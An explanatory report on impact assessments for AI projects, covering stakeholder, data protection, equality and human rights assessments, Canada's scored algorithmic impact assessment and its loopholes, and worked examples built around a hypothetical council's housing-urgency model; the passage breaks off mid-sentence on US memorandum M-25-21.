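# Impact assessments for AI projects: stakeholder, equality, data protection, human rights and bias assessments

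## What an impact assessment is and why AI projects face several

An impact assessment is a documented process that an organisation starts before it takes a decision. The organisation predicts how a project will affect people and records what it will do about those effects. Governments developed the technique for projects that might damage the environment, and regulators and companies later applied it to privacy and human rights. Public bodies and firms now use it on AI systems, ideally while the system is still a proposal that the team can change or drop.

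An AI project often faces more than one impact assessment. A system that handles personal data, helps decide who gets a benefit and might treat some groups worse than others may need separate assessments of data protection, human rights and equality, each with its own template and legal basis. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, surveyed the field in *AI assurance?* (2023) and found no standard process and no common vocabulary.

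A hypothetical council receives more applications for emergency housing support than its caseworkers can read promptly. It plans to use a model to score each application for urgency, so that caseworkers see the most urgent first. The model would learn from past applications and caseworkers' decisions on them. Caseworkers would still decide who gets help.

### Impact, harm, risk and what remains

An *impact* is any effect of the system on people, good or bad, such as when a family with nowhere to sleep gets a call the same day instead of the following week. A *harm* is a bad effect that actually happens, such as when a woman fleeing a violent partner waits nine days because the model gave her application a low score. The Ada Lovelace Institute distinguishes possible outcomes from actual harm in this way, but acknowledges that people who write about the methods often use the words interchangeably.

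*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The EU's AI Act defines it the same way (European Commission, *Article 3*). In the housing case, one risk is that the model gives low scores to people who write little English. The size of that risk depends on how often this would happen and how badly the delay would harm them.

Assessors usually judge *severity* by the criteria in the United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are an impact's scale, scope and "irremediable character". These mean how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and how far anyone can put it right. An hour's delay to one application is a low-severity harm, while putting two hundred families at the bottom of the list in January is a severe one, because nobody can undo the nights they spend outdoors.

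A *safeguard* is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. For example, the council might have a caseworker read every low-scoring application within two days. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the safeguard in place. Someone can still be harmed during those two days, and a caseworker who has seen the low score may only skim the application.

These definitions don't specify whose risk the team is assessing, and official documents differ on this. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) defines a risk as a potential future event that affects "your objectives", meaning the organisation's. A wrongly low score can seriously affect an applicant but have little effect on the council's objectives. The toolkit is broader than its definition, since its nine categories of risk include unfairness, lack of redress and damage to people's wellbeing. But the definition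 still matters when the team chooses whether to avoid, limit, transfer or accept a risk. The toolkit treats acceptance as appropriate when the risk is within the organisation's own tolerance, so the council could accept a risk of wrongly low scores that applicants would bear. The United Nations allows companies to include human rights in their ordinary risk management only if they consider risks to the people whose rights are at stake as well as risks to the company.

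Risk scores can also obscure severity. Under the UK toolkit, teams rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ("impact" here means roughly what the human rights literature calls severity). A catastrophic event, such as a death, with a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening rates 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact, giving a risk score of 10. A near-certain event with an impact of 2 also scores 10. A team that ranks its risks by the product alone will treat the two as equal.

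### How an assessment differs from an audit or a test

The Ada Lovelace Institute describes algorithmic audits as external scrutiny, usually of a system already in use. An auditor may test inputs and outputs, check whether the developer completed the required steps, or study how the system is affecting the institution around it. An impact assessment usually starts earlier, when there may be no system to inspect, so it relies on predictions based on prompts, workshops, documents, and conversations with developers and people the system may affect.

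A technical test is narrower than either. It measures a property of the model, such as recall, which for the council would be the share of truly urgent applications that the model marks as urgent. Good recall on old cases would be reassuring, but it would not show that some applicants have no working phone when the caseworker rings, or that others may not apply at all once they hear that a computer scores the form. And if the test treats caseworkers' past decisions as the right answers, a model that repeats their mistakes will pass it.

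Roger Clarke, an Australian privacy consultant, similarly distinguishes a privacy impact assessment, which he calls "proactive and open-ended", from a check of compliance with existing law or an audit after the system has gone live (Clarke, 2008). These categories overlap in practice. An audit can form part of an impact assessment, and work called an "audit" in some methods is called an assessment in others. An assessment should use any available test results as evidence.

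### From environmental statements to algorithms

The ancestor of all these assessments is the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in December 1969 and which became law on 1 January 1970. At a Senate hearing that April, witnesses led by the political scientist Lynton Caldwell had urged Congress to include an "action-forcing" mechanism. The result was the environmental impact statement. For any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment, the responsible official must write a detailed statement of

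- the environmental impact,
- the adverse effects that the agency cannot avoid,
- the alternatives,
- the trade-off between short-term use and long-term productivity, and
- any irreversible commitment of resources.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, calls the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) the first federal statute to take the "impact statement" approach in *National Environmental Policy Act*. Under NEPA, the agency preparing a statement must consult other agencies and publish the statement with their comments.

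NEPA does not oblige an agency to choose the greener option. The Supreme Court held this in 1980, and in May 2025, in a case about a railway in Utah, it called the law a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as the law firm Perkins Coie reports in *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*. For decades, though, opponents of a project could sue, claiming that the statement was missing or inadequate. ACUS notes that agencies frequently lost, after which the court halted the project until the paperwork was in order. Opponents now have less leverage. The 2025 ruling recognised that a defective statement need not always suspend the agency's decision, and the White House council that oversees NEPA has withdrawn all its regulations on what a statement must contain, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of NEPA Review*.

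Privacy specialists borrowed the idea and tried to fix its weaknesses. Clarke (2009) traces privacy impact assessment to two sources, the environmental statement and the "technology assessment" that an office of the US Congress practised from 1972 to 1995. Environmental statements had by then made many people cynical, because if the law requires only a document, one that glosses over the problems can satisfy it and the project can go ahead regardless. Privacy specialists therefore shifted attention to the process that produces the document, with early publication, public consultation and review. They also had a gap in privacy law to fill. A US federal commission complained in 1977 that the Privacy Act of 1974 gave nobody a way to ask whether a particular record-keeping system should "exist at all".

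Privacy impact assessments spread from the mid-1990s, and privacy commissioners in Canada, New Zealand and Australia were among the first to develop them systematically. Clarke offers two possible explanations for their success without choosing between them. The public may have grown angry about surveillance, leading large organisations to give up some power, or organisations may have watched unpopular schemes fail and begun to treat privacy as another risk to manage. Either motive could produce the same assessment forms, but an organisation that mainly wants public acceptance has less reason to record that its project should stop.

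Human rights assessments came next, when the United Nations' Guiding Principles of 2011 asked every business to carry out "human rights due diligence". This means assessing actual and potential impacts, acting on the findings, tracking whether the response works, and telling outsiders about it. The Principles call for an assessment before a new activity starts, again before major changes, and periodically after that. It should cover all internationally recognised human rights and involve meaningful consultation with the groups that the activity may affect. The United Nations recommends starting early partly because the terms of a contract can already raise or lower the risk, which applies directly to anyone buying software.

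In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, brought these strands together for automated systems. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, proposed that US public agencies do five things:

1. Assess their existing and planned automated decision systems for effects on fairness, justice and bias.
2. Set up a way for outside researchers to review the systems over time.
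3. Tell the public about the systems, and publish the assessments, before acquiring anything.
4. Invite public comment.
5. Give people a way to challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use.

Reisman and colleagues drew explicitly on NEPA, including its comment period. They wanted the review to take place before the agency signs a contract, while the public and elected officials could still object. They also wanted it to cover systems that agencies get without buying them. The data company Palantir had given its analytics platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council. They considered Europe's data protection assessments inadequate because organisations did not share them with the public and the process did not provide for review by outside researchers.

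### Who must assess, and what makes them

The assessments that an AI project may face fall into three groups, according to how binding they are. Some are *required by statute*, so a regulator or a court can act against an organisation that skips them. Some are *required by a government's instructions to its own departments*. The main example is Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued by the Treasury Board in 2019, which binds federal departments but not private companies. The rest are *voluntary guidance*, such as the UK toolkit. A team that ignores guidance breaks no law, although a funder or a customer can make following it a condition of a contract. The Guiding Principles also belong in this group, because the United Nations treats the responsibility to respect human rights as separate from legal liability, which it leaves largely to national law.

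The law may also divide duties according to an organisation's role. Under the AI Act, a *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. If the council bought its housing model from a software company, the company would be the provider and the council the deployer. If the council built the model for its own use, it would be both.

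The Act's heaviest duties apply to *high-risk AI systems*. Many of these have listed uses in eight sensitive areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential public services, according to *High-risk AI systems* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for these listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Whether a system is on the list depends on its purpose, which can be hard to classify. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a system that evaluates whether someone is eligible for essential public assistance is high-risk, but one that only works out which office or official should handle an application is not. A model that ranks applications by urgency lies somewhere between the two, and a council in an EU country would need to know whether it was high-risk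 before it knew its duties. The AI Act would not ordinarily apply to a British council that used such a model only in the UK.

A *protected characteristic* is a trait, such as race, sex, disability or age, that equality law forbids using as a reason to treat someone less favourably. A model can disadvantage a group even when the trait is not among its inputs, because another variable can act as a proxy for it. Postcode, for instance, can track ethnicity. Under the UK toolkit, teams should check their data for such proxies.

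### The family of assessments

No legislature designed these assessments as a set. Each grew up around a different interest, and a new one has seldom replaced an old one. The UK toolkit tells project teams to consider, at a minimum, human rights law, equality law, data protection law, intellectual property, the Social Value Act and any AI law that applies. Researchers have added many methods of their own. Skoric, Ghebreab and Sileno, in *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, cite a 2023 review of 38 methods for assessing AI's impact which found that they lacked coherence on key points. The main members of the family are these:

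| Assessment | What it examines | What makes a team do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stakeholder impact assessment (SIA) | All the individual and social effects of an AI project, at design, development and deployment | Voluntary guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI |
| Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | High risks to people from the processing of their personal data | Statute: Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and of the UK GDPR |
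| Equality impact assessment (EIA) | Effects on people with protected characteristics | In Britain, a statutory duty lies behind it: the public sector equality duty (PSED) in the Equality Act 2010 |
| Human rights impact assessment (HRIA) | Effects measured against internationally recognised human rights | Mostly voluntary |
| HUDERIA | An AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Voluntary: a non-binding method from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU |
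| Fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) | Effects of a high-risk AI system on the rights of the people it is used on | Statute: Article 27 of the AI Act, for certain deployers |
| Algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) | The general effects of an automated system; in Canada, through a scored questionnaire | In Canada, government instructions to federal departments; elsewhere it varies |
| Bias audit | Whether a system's outputs differ between groups | Varies by place and by use |

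Most of the methods share a basic structure. The Ada Lovelace Institute breaks risk and impact assessments into five components: identifying the risks, ranking them, planning safeguards, monitoring what happens, and communicating the findings. The plan can include the option not to go ahead. Methods differ more in who does the assessment and who sees it. In Canada's questionnaire the project team ranks the risks, whereas in a method for Britain's National Health Service a panel of patients, doctors and nurses ranks them. Public bodies are commonly advised to publish their assessments, but outsiders may never learn that private and voluntary assessments took place.

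## Stakeholder impact assessment: the broadest set of questions

A stakeholder impact assessment (SIA) covers all the effects an AI project might have on people, whether or not a law protects them from those effects. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019) set out the first version. The Alan Turing Institute published this guidance with the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Government Digital Service as the UK's official advice to the public sector on AI ethics. In 2021, the government called for an update in its National AI Strategy. The Institute expanded the guidance into eight workbooks for training civil servants, which *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Alan Turing Institute, 2024) introduces.

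Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) give the current template in *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two*. They use "sustainability" to mean looking after a system's effects on people for as long as it runs. The project team fills in one part of the template when it designs the project, another once it has a trained model, and a third repeatedly while the system is in use.

### The four values behind the questions

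The questions grew out of four values. Leslie drew them from bioethics, which deals with the autonomy and welfare of individuals, and from human rights, which deals with what society owes to everyone. He named them the SUM values, because they should "support, underwrite, and motivate" responsible work:

- **Respect** the dignity of individuals, including their ability to make informed decisions, to be heard and to live by their own plans.
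- **Connect** with one another, which means protecting human contact and social cohesion and bringing a range of people into the project.
- **Care** for everyone's wellbeing, do no harm and reduce the risk of misuse.
- **Protect** equal treatment, social justice and the public interest, including the interests of future generations and the biosphere.

Leslie and colleagues offer these values to start a conversation and do not claim that they cover every moral concern. Almost any harm fits under at least one of them, but they are so broad that a single value can contain conflicting aims. The value Protect, for example, includes both treating people equally and advancing the interests of as many people as possible. If the council's emergency housing model shortened the average wait by making a few applicants wait much longer, it would serve the second aim but undermine the first.

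### Design: before anyone builds the system

The design part is the longest and starts with whether to use AI at all, a question the 2019 prototype did not include. The team compares an AI system with its existing technology and processes, and considers users' needs, the available data, staff and money, and the kind of policy problem it faces. The team must also say whether anyone has checked the human rights practices of every business in the supply chain, a check that would be a lot of work for a small council.

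The next topic is the *target variable*, the outcome the model learns to predict. An organisation's goal is usually something nobody can measure directly, such as need or suitability, so the team picks a measurable stand-in. The template includes a question about whether the stand-in is a reasonable translation of the goal, given how it could affect people.

In the workbook's case study, a fictional borough wants 10,000 new homes in ten years, half of them affordable, and plans to use a model to classify every site in the area as suitable or unsuitable for housing. The training data label sites the borough has already accepted for housing as "suitable" and an equal number of other sites as "unsuitable". But the borough's planners have only ever considered sites that developers, landowners and estate agents proposed. The data may therefore label some sites unsuitable only because nobody proposed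 them, and those are the sites the project is supposed to find. Testing the model against the same labels would not reveal this mistake, but a careful answer to the target variable question could.

Five questions then cover effects on individuals' autonomy, ability to flourish, physical and mental integrity, freedom of thought and expression, and privacy. Another twelve cover society and the biosphere, though the one about discriminatory harassment appears twice. They include questions about unequal economic effects, loss of human contact, freedom of assembly, the quality of public information, the right to a fair trial and the interests of future generations. Many of the questions will not apply to a given system, and the wording often allows for that with "if at all".

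A team can answer every question and still learn nothing. The table gives invented answers for the emergency housing model.

| Question in the template | Empty answer | Useful answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is "building an AI model or tool" the right solution? | Yes. AI will make the service more efficient. | We timed 200 applications. Most of the delay came from missing documents, which a model would not fix. We will try a shorter form for eight weeks before deciding. |
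| "Is this a fair, reasonable, and widely acceptable definition?" | Yes. The model learns from caseworkers' expert judgement. | Only partly. It learns which cases caseworkers opened first, and they sometimes opened the easy ones. Two caseworkers will rank 300 old cases by danger to the applicant, and we will train on those rankings. |
| "How might it enhance or diminish their autonomy?" | It will not, because a caseworker makes the final decision. | Applicants cannot challenge a score they do not know about. We will tell them about it and how to ask a caseworker to reread the form. |
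| "Might any disparate socioeconomic impacts result from its deployment?" | No. The model does not use income. | People who apply by phone may score lower, because staff type short notes. Many of them cannot afford internet access. Caseworkers will read every phone application the same day. |

A later reader could check the useful answers against what happened. It would be much harder to show that the empty ones were wrong.

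After these general questions, the template leaves a blank section where the team lists concerns specific to its sector and states what it is doing about them. This may be the most valuable part, because a general form won't cover problems such as an applicant's phone running out of credit. It also depends most on what the team knows, so Leslie and colleagues recommend asking affected people for their concerns too. The team finishes by checking its answers against the project summary report, an earlier document that describes the project and the people it may affect. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024) introduces this report.

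### Development: does the first assessment still hold?

After training and testing the model, the team revisits its answers from the design stage. The template's two main questions for this stage are whether the model's objective, design and test results still match the original assessment, and whether new concerns have come up. The team also sets a date for the next review.

Technical decisions can unintentionally change a project's social effects. In the fictional borough, the model finds too few sites because it accepts only those with little green or public space. The team fixes this by removing green and public space from the model's inputs. It also changes the model to include commercial buildings, following a new planning policy. The borough's completed SIA reports acceptable test results. It also states that the design assessment did not cover these changes and that the team "will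 closely monitor potential issues and feedback".

That answer is empty because it does not specify what the team will measure, who will look at the results or what would make them put the input back. Later in the story, a developer applies to build on a community garden. The team does better on commercial buildings. It recognises that local businesses could suffer and gives their owners more weight in the next consultation, but landlords still refuse to renew the businesses' leases.

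Leslie and colleagues probably planted these problems for trainees to find, since the exercise is to work out how the changes might harm people. The case still shows a weakness in the form, which at this stage includes a question about whether the team has new concerns but none about what the team will do about them. Because the case is fictional, it is not evidence that real SIAs fail.

### Deployment: what went wrong, and what has changed?

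While the system is in use, the team records any unintended harm and the planned remedy. It must also consider *distributional shift*, which happens when the people or conditions the model is used on no longer match those in its training data. This can make the model perform worse even if its code hasn't changed.

Leslie and colleagues give an example from children's social care. Some models predict abuse or neglect partly from whether a parent was in foster care as a child. They attribute this link in past data to foster care and similar services often failing to help. If reforms made those services work, the link would weaken. A model trained on the old data would still treat former foster children as more dangerous parents, so it would become more unfair as the services improved.

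The team can respond by updating the model or withdrawing it, and the workbook describes the result of each. An update would restore the green space input and the borough would still meet its housing target, but small businesses would keep losing their premises. If the team withdraws the model, residents can debate what "affordable" should mean, but housebuilding falls back to its old rate.

Under the template, teams choose how often to review, in proportion to the scale of the possible impact. This suits a method that has to work for both a spelling checker and a child protection model, but it also lets a team that expects bad news put off the next review.

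### Weighing one value against another

An assessment this broad will reveal conflicts between values. Leslie and colleagues describe an overburdened planning service that could use an automated system to make building sites available much faster. More people would get homes sooner, which serves the public good. But the system would also end the slow consultations in which residents and council staff talk and come to trust one another, which damages the value of Connect.

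They suggest two approaches to the conflict. Under a *consequences-based* approach, the team judges an action by its results, so it would ask whether the benefit of faster housing outweighs the harm to social ties. Under a *principles-based* approach, some duties hold whatever the results. If protecting social cohesion is one of these duties, the team cannot justify breaking it by providing more homes. In the workshop, trainees apply both approaches to pairs of conflicting values and write a plan for balancing them.

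This describes the conflict clearly, but the two approaches can give opposite answers, and the team still has to choose between them. Leslie and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that results may matter more when the benefits far outweigh the harm of setting a principle aside, and principles may matter more when a cherished right is at stake. Both conditions can hold at once. In the borough, applications from homeless people have risen by 25 per cent in three years, so the benefit of faster building is large, but residents may also cherish their right to a say in what is built next door. Another of the workbook's examples, lying to a murderer to save the person hiding in your cellar, seems easy only because most people already know which answer they want.

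The labels "consequence" and "principle" can also be swapped. In the workbook's example, housing is the good consequence and social cohesion is the principle. Someone else could treat housing as the principle, because people have a right to a home, and value consultation for its consequences, because neighbours notice bad sites.

The answers "will always be tricky", according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Stakeholder Impact Assessment*, an online version of the guidance. The Institute doesn't claim to have a formula, so it recommends that team members and stakeholders talk them through. The discussion should be sincere, impartial and free of coercion, and should include everyone with an interest in the outcome. Leslie and colleagues admit that real discussions are rarely like this, because powerful people tend to steer them. They recommend watching for imbalances of power and giving training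 and technical help to people who have lacked such support.

In the borough exercise, the trainees discuss their plans and then vote on whether to build the model. Whatever they decide, the script has the council go ahead with a changed proposal. Neighbours can still comment on each planning application. The council introduces the model in a small area first and expands its use in steps, each subject to an SIA.

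The original proposal combined a model for finding sites with a waiver that let developers skip consultation with neighbours. The borough could keep the model and drop the waiver, which would remove much of the conflict without help from either moral theory. It would lose some speed, since the waiver would have cut the time for each application from as much as three months to two weeks. Writing out both sides of a conflict may well help a team spot a redesign like this. When there isn't one, somebody has to choose between the two sides, and the template gives no standard for choosing.

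The Alan Turing Institute's *Anticipate impacts*, from its later teaching material, fills part of that gap. It adds the United Nations' criteria for severity, which the SIA template lacks, and a mitigation plan that assigns each task to particular people. Teams that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe, especially where delay would make a harm more difficult to undo. The borough, for example, could not easily restore a garden once flats had been built on it, whereas it could reopen a consultation next year.

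The UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025, advises teams that face a trade-off to consult legal and human rights frameworks, which may rule out an option before anyone weighs it. Under the government's AI Risk Management Toolkit, teams consult stakeholders and experts, then score even effects that are hard to quantify, such as a loss of public trust. But people who disagree about the value of consultation will probably also disagree about how to score it.

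### The governance framework around the SIA

An SIA can contain good answers that nobody acts on. The Alan Turing Institute therefore makes it one part of a *process-based governance framework*, which sets out what the team must do at each stage of a project, who is responsible, when they must return to it and how they record it in a process log. Its guide for the Department for Business and Trade, *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023), lists fourteen items for the log. The first is a judgement about whether the product is really AI, since suppliers sometimes use the term loosely. Others include the SIA, a data factsheet, a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the roles of team members and a monitoring plan. If the borough had kept a proper log, it would have had to record who would carry out its promise to "closely monitor", and when.

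The department's guide also requires the team to rate the use of AI on a traffic light system. Green means that the use is appropriate with ordinary oversight. Amber means that the team must complete a detailed risk analysis and an SIA, and put safeguards in place, before using the system. Red means that the risks outweigh the benefits. One worked example is a chatbot that helps people find government documents in several languages. It gets a green light on several conditions, including that it offers translation only into languages where it is at least 95 per cent accurate. A language model that would predict supply chain problems for policymakers and investors gets a red light. The Institute's reasons, in 2023, were that nobody fully understood the possible harms or could fully audit the outputs, and that bad advice could cause large financial losses.

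### Legal status and evidence of use

No law requires an SIA. Leslie and colleagues contrast it with DPIAs and equality impact assessments (EIAs), which they call obligatory, although the law on EIAs is more complicated than that. They argue that these two "go only part of the way" towards identifying how an AI project could affect individuals and society, and they want teams to complete all three. The SIA's privacy question supplements the DPIA, and its question about equal treatment supplements the EIA.

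The claim is plausible for some of the harms in the borough, such as the loss of contact between residents and council staff. But Leslie and colleagues do not test it by comparing completed assessments of the same project. They also describe EIAs as dealing specifically with race, gender and disability. The Equality Act 2010 protects other characteristics too, including age and religion, so the gap is narrower than their description suggests.

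There is very little evidence that anyone uses the SIA. The Ministry of Justice helped test the workbook's activities, but those are training exercises. The Department for Business and Trade worked with the Institute on its guide, and the department's digital director praised the approach in a foreword. This shows interest in the method but doesn't show that any team there has completed an SIA. No completed SIA of a working government system appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether teams give useful answers.

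The public could have read teams' stakeholder impact assessments (SIAs) if teams had followed the original guidance. In 2019 Leslie told teams to publish the SIA before launching the system, and to consult the public before each later review. The 2023 template still has a space for the dates of public consultation, but the workbook does not repeat the instruction to publish. That omission fits poorly with the purposes Leslie and colleagues give for the SIA, which include building public confidence and demonstrating diligence to the wider public. Teams may also be turning to newer tools, such as the self-assessment tool that the *Data and AI Ethics Framework* tells them to use.

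Research on British councils, though not specific to the SIA, gives little reason to expect its wide use. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity workers about responsible AI, with a focus on services for children with special educational needs and disabilities. Reviewing earlier studies, they report that most councils rely on general project management rather than a dedicated ethical framework, and that the use of algorithmic impact assessments is sporadic.

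Interviewees also reported that some council staff secretly put sensitive case notes into ChatGPT. An assessment that begins with a project proposal will miss this use. Councils also depend on a small number of suppliers, and one interviewee described councils as "at the mercy of vendors". A council that cannot find out how a supplier defined the target variable cannot properly answer one of the first questions in the template. In its guide for the Department for Business and Trade, the Institute includes a procurement tool and tells teams to examine a supplier's design choices as far as is feasible, but how much they can examine will depend partly on what the supplier is willing to disclose.

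## Other general AI assessments: Canada's scored questionnaire, US rules and the ISO standard

In Canada's algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), a federal department mostly picks from fixed answers, each worth a number of points, and the total determines which safeguards it must adopt. In a stakeholder impact assessment, by contrast, the team answers in its own words and its answers have no automatic consequences.

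The AIA is part of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Directive applies when a system makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes systems that leave the final decision to an official. A model that sorts applications by criteria it generated itself is covered, but software that only checks whether every box is filled in is not. A Canadian federal department would therefore need an AIA to run the emergency housing model.

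The Directive has some large gaps. It does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces or national security systems, and it covers systems from before April 2020 only if a department significantly modifies them.

### How the score works

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk questions produce a *raw impact score*, and the mitigation questions produce a *mitigation score*. The last column of the table gives invented scores for the housing model.

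| Area | What it covers | Questions | Maximum | Housing model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | Reasons for automating, the groups it serves, legal authority | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | What it does and who built it | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can be explained, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and how reversible they are | 20 | 52 | 30 |
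| Data | Personal information, security classification, accuracy | 16 | 55 | 27 |
| **Raw impact score** | | **65** | **169** | **92** |
| Consultations | Whom the department consulted, and when | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Other mitigation | Data quality, fair procedure, privacy | 37 | 67 | 54 |
| **Mitigation score** | | **41** | **77** | **60** |

If the mitigation score is below 80 per cent of its maximum, it has no effect. At 80 per cent or more, the department deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the impact level:

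- Level I (little to no impact): 0 to 25 per cent
- Level II (moderate): 26 to 50 per cent
- Level III (high): 51 to 75 per cent
- Level IV (very high): 76 to 100 per cent

The housing model's mitigation score is 60 out of 77, or 78 per cent, so the department deducts nothing from the raw score. The raw score is 92 out of 169, or 54 per cent, which puts the model at Level III.

Now suppose the team gains two more mitigation points, perhaps by consulting one more group. The mitigation score rises to 62, just over 80 per cent, so the raw score, which the first 60 points had not reduced, falls by 15 per cent to 78.2. That is 46 per cent of the maximum, and the model drops to Level II.

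### What each level requires

The department completes the AIA at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, whatever the impact level. It must publish the final version in English and French on the government's open data portal, then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

Other duties increase with the level. The table follows the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, so the adopted wording may differ.

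| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell people about the system in plain language | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside expert review, with at least a summary published | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Explain each refusal to the person concerned | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who may make the final decision | The system | The system | A human | A human |
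| Who approves the launch | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

Sources other than the draft also support the most important divisions between levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* also requires expert review from Level II upwards, and the 2023 text of the Directive already required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The duty to give notice at Level I is less certain. A model that helps prioritise benefit recalculations scored 30, which placed it at Level I, and needed neither notice nor peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*.

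For the housing model, the two extra mitigation points would remove the Directive's requirement that a caseworker make the final decision, though the department could still keep caseworkers in that role.

### What the published assessments show

Departments were slow to start submitting AIAs. Soon after the Directive appeared, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that only one existed, submitted by the Treasury Board itself. By August 2024 there were 22, nearly half of them from the immigration department, according to *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024), written for the World Privacy Forum, a research group.

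Nobody can calculate a compliance rate by comparing that total with the 409 systems in the federal AI register, which the government released in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that departments use 86 per cent of those systems internally, for efficiency. Many of these probably make no administrative decisions and so need no AIA. The register also includes systems still in development. Even so, the gap between the two totals is wide enough to justify checking the register system by system.

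Benoit Deshaies, who helped run the process, told Kaye that the quality of the assessments had improved over five years but was still uneven. IT departments had often completed the early ones without involving people who understood human rights or the relevant law. Departments can get help from his team but don't have to take it.

Publication has nevertheless given outsiders information they could not get before. William Tao, an immigration lawyer who had criticised the process, was surprised to find that the immigration department had published a supporting analysis by gender and age with one AIA. He and his colleagues had requested such analyses before, with little success. This one helped them discover that travel history and country of origin affected how a triage tool categorised applicants.

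The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed peer review and the timing of AIA releases among the Directive's challenges. An assessment published after launch is still useful to a lawyer like Tao, but it comes too late for anyone who wants to object to the system. Amendments in 2023 then required departments to publish the AIA and the peer review findings before launch.

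A completed AIA can also miss what matters to the people affected. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared applicants' Reddit posts with the AIA and peer review of a tool that sorts visitor visa applications by risk. The official documents emphasised transparency and limited impacts. Applicants were using one another's cases to try to work out how officials decided, and for many of them the wait was itself a harm, which the AIA did not adequately capture. Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants, and they usually can't tell whether the tool, an official or a backlog caused their delay, so the study is better evidence of a question missing from the AIA than of harm by the tool.

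### Does a score make systems comparable, or invite gaming?

The main argument for scoring is that it matches the strictness of the requirements to the level of risk, which is how Dawn Hall, Deshaies's colleague, described it to Kaye. A department can't simply declare its system harmless, because the score comes from 65 answers that others can read and dispute.

Comparisons between systems are less reliable because the scoring has changed between versions. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum raw score of 126, compared with 169 now. A raw score of 40 would have meant Level II then but would mean Level I today. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, mistakenly gives the maximum scores as 51 and 34, which were the numbers of questions in that earlier version.

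Adding up the points also lets low scores in one area offset high scores in another. A system with the worst possible answer to every question about the decision and its impact would score 60 points, or 36 per cent, which alone would put it at Level II. It would need another 26 points from the other four areas to reach Level III, where a human must decide. Most harmful systems would probably score those points, since they tend to use personal data. But the published scoring rules have no override for a single catastrophic effect, and the data questions carry slightly more weight than the impact questions. Methods that rate each right separately avoid this problem.

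The instructions make the problem worse by requiring a team that doesn't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it also means that a team could lower its score by not finding out the answers to risk questions. If the housing team did not know the answers to risk questions that would have added eight points, its raw score would be 84 instead of 92 and the model would fall to Level II.

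Teams can also earn mitigation points with little effort if plans count as much as results. According to *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, the data quality section included questions about whether the department *planned* to check its data for bias and publish the findings. A team just short of the 80 per cent threshold therefore has a good reason to promise one more check.

Peer review is the main defence against understated risks. The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* requires reviewers to say whether the documents support the answers and whether any discrepancy points to a different impact level. Yet a system at Level I gets no peer review, so a department that understates its risks far enough also avoids the people most likely to notice. This gives departments an incentive to understate risks, but it does not show that they have done so. Scoring unknown risks at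 the highest value and having someone outside the project check a sample of Level I assessments are simple changes that would weaken the incentive.

### The US federal government: a signature instead of a score

The US Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council also produced a questionnaire, meant to help federal agencies "begin to assess risk" from automated decisions. The current duty to assess impacts involves no score and comes from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025.

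The memorandum covers *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must complete an impact assessment that documents
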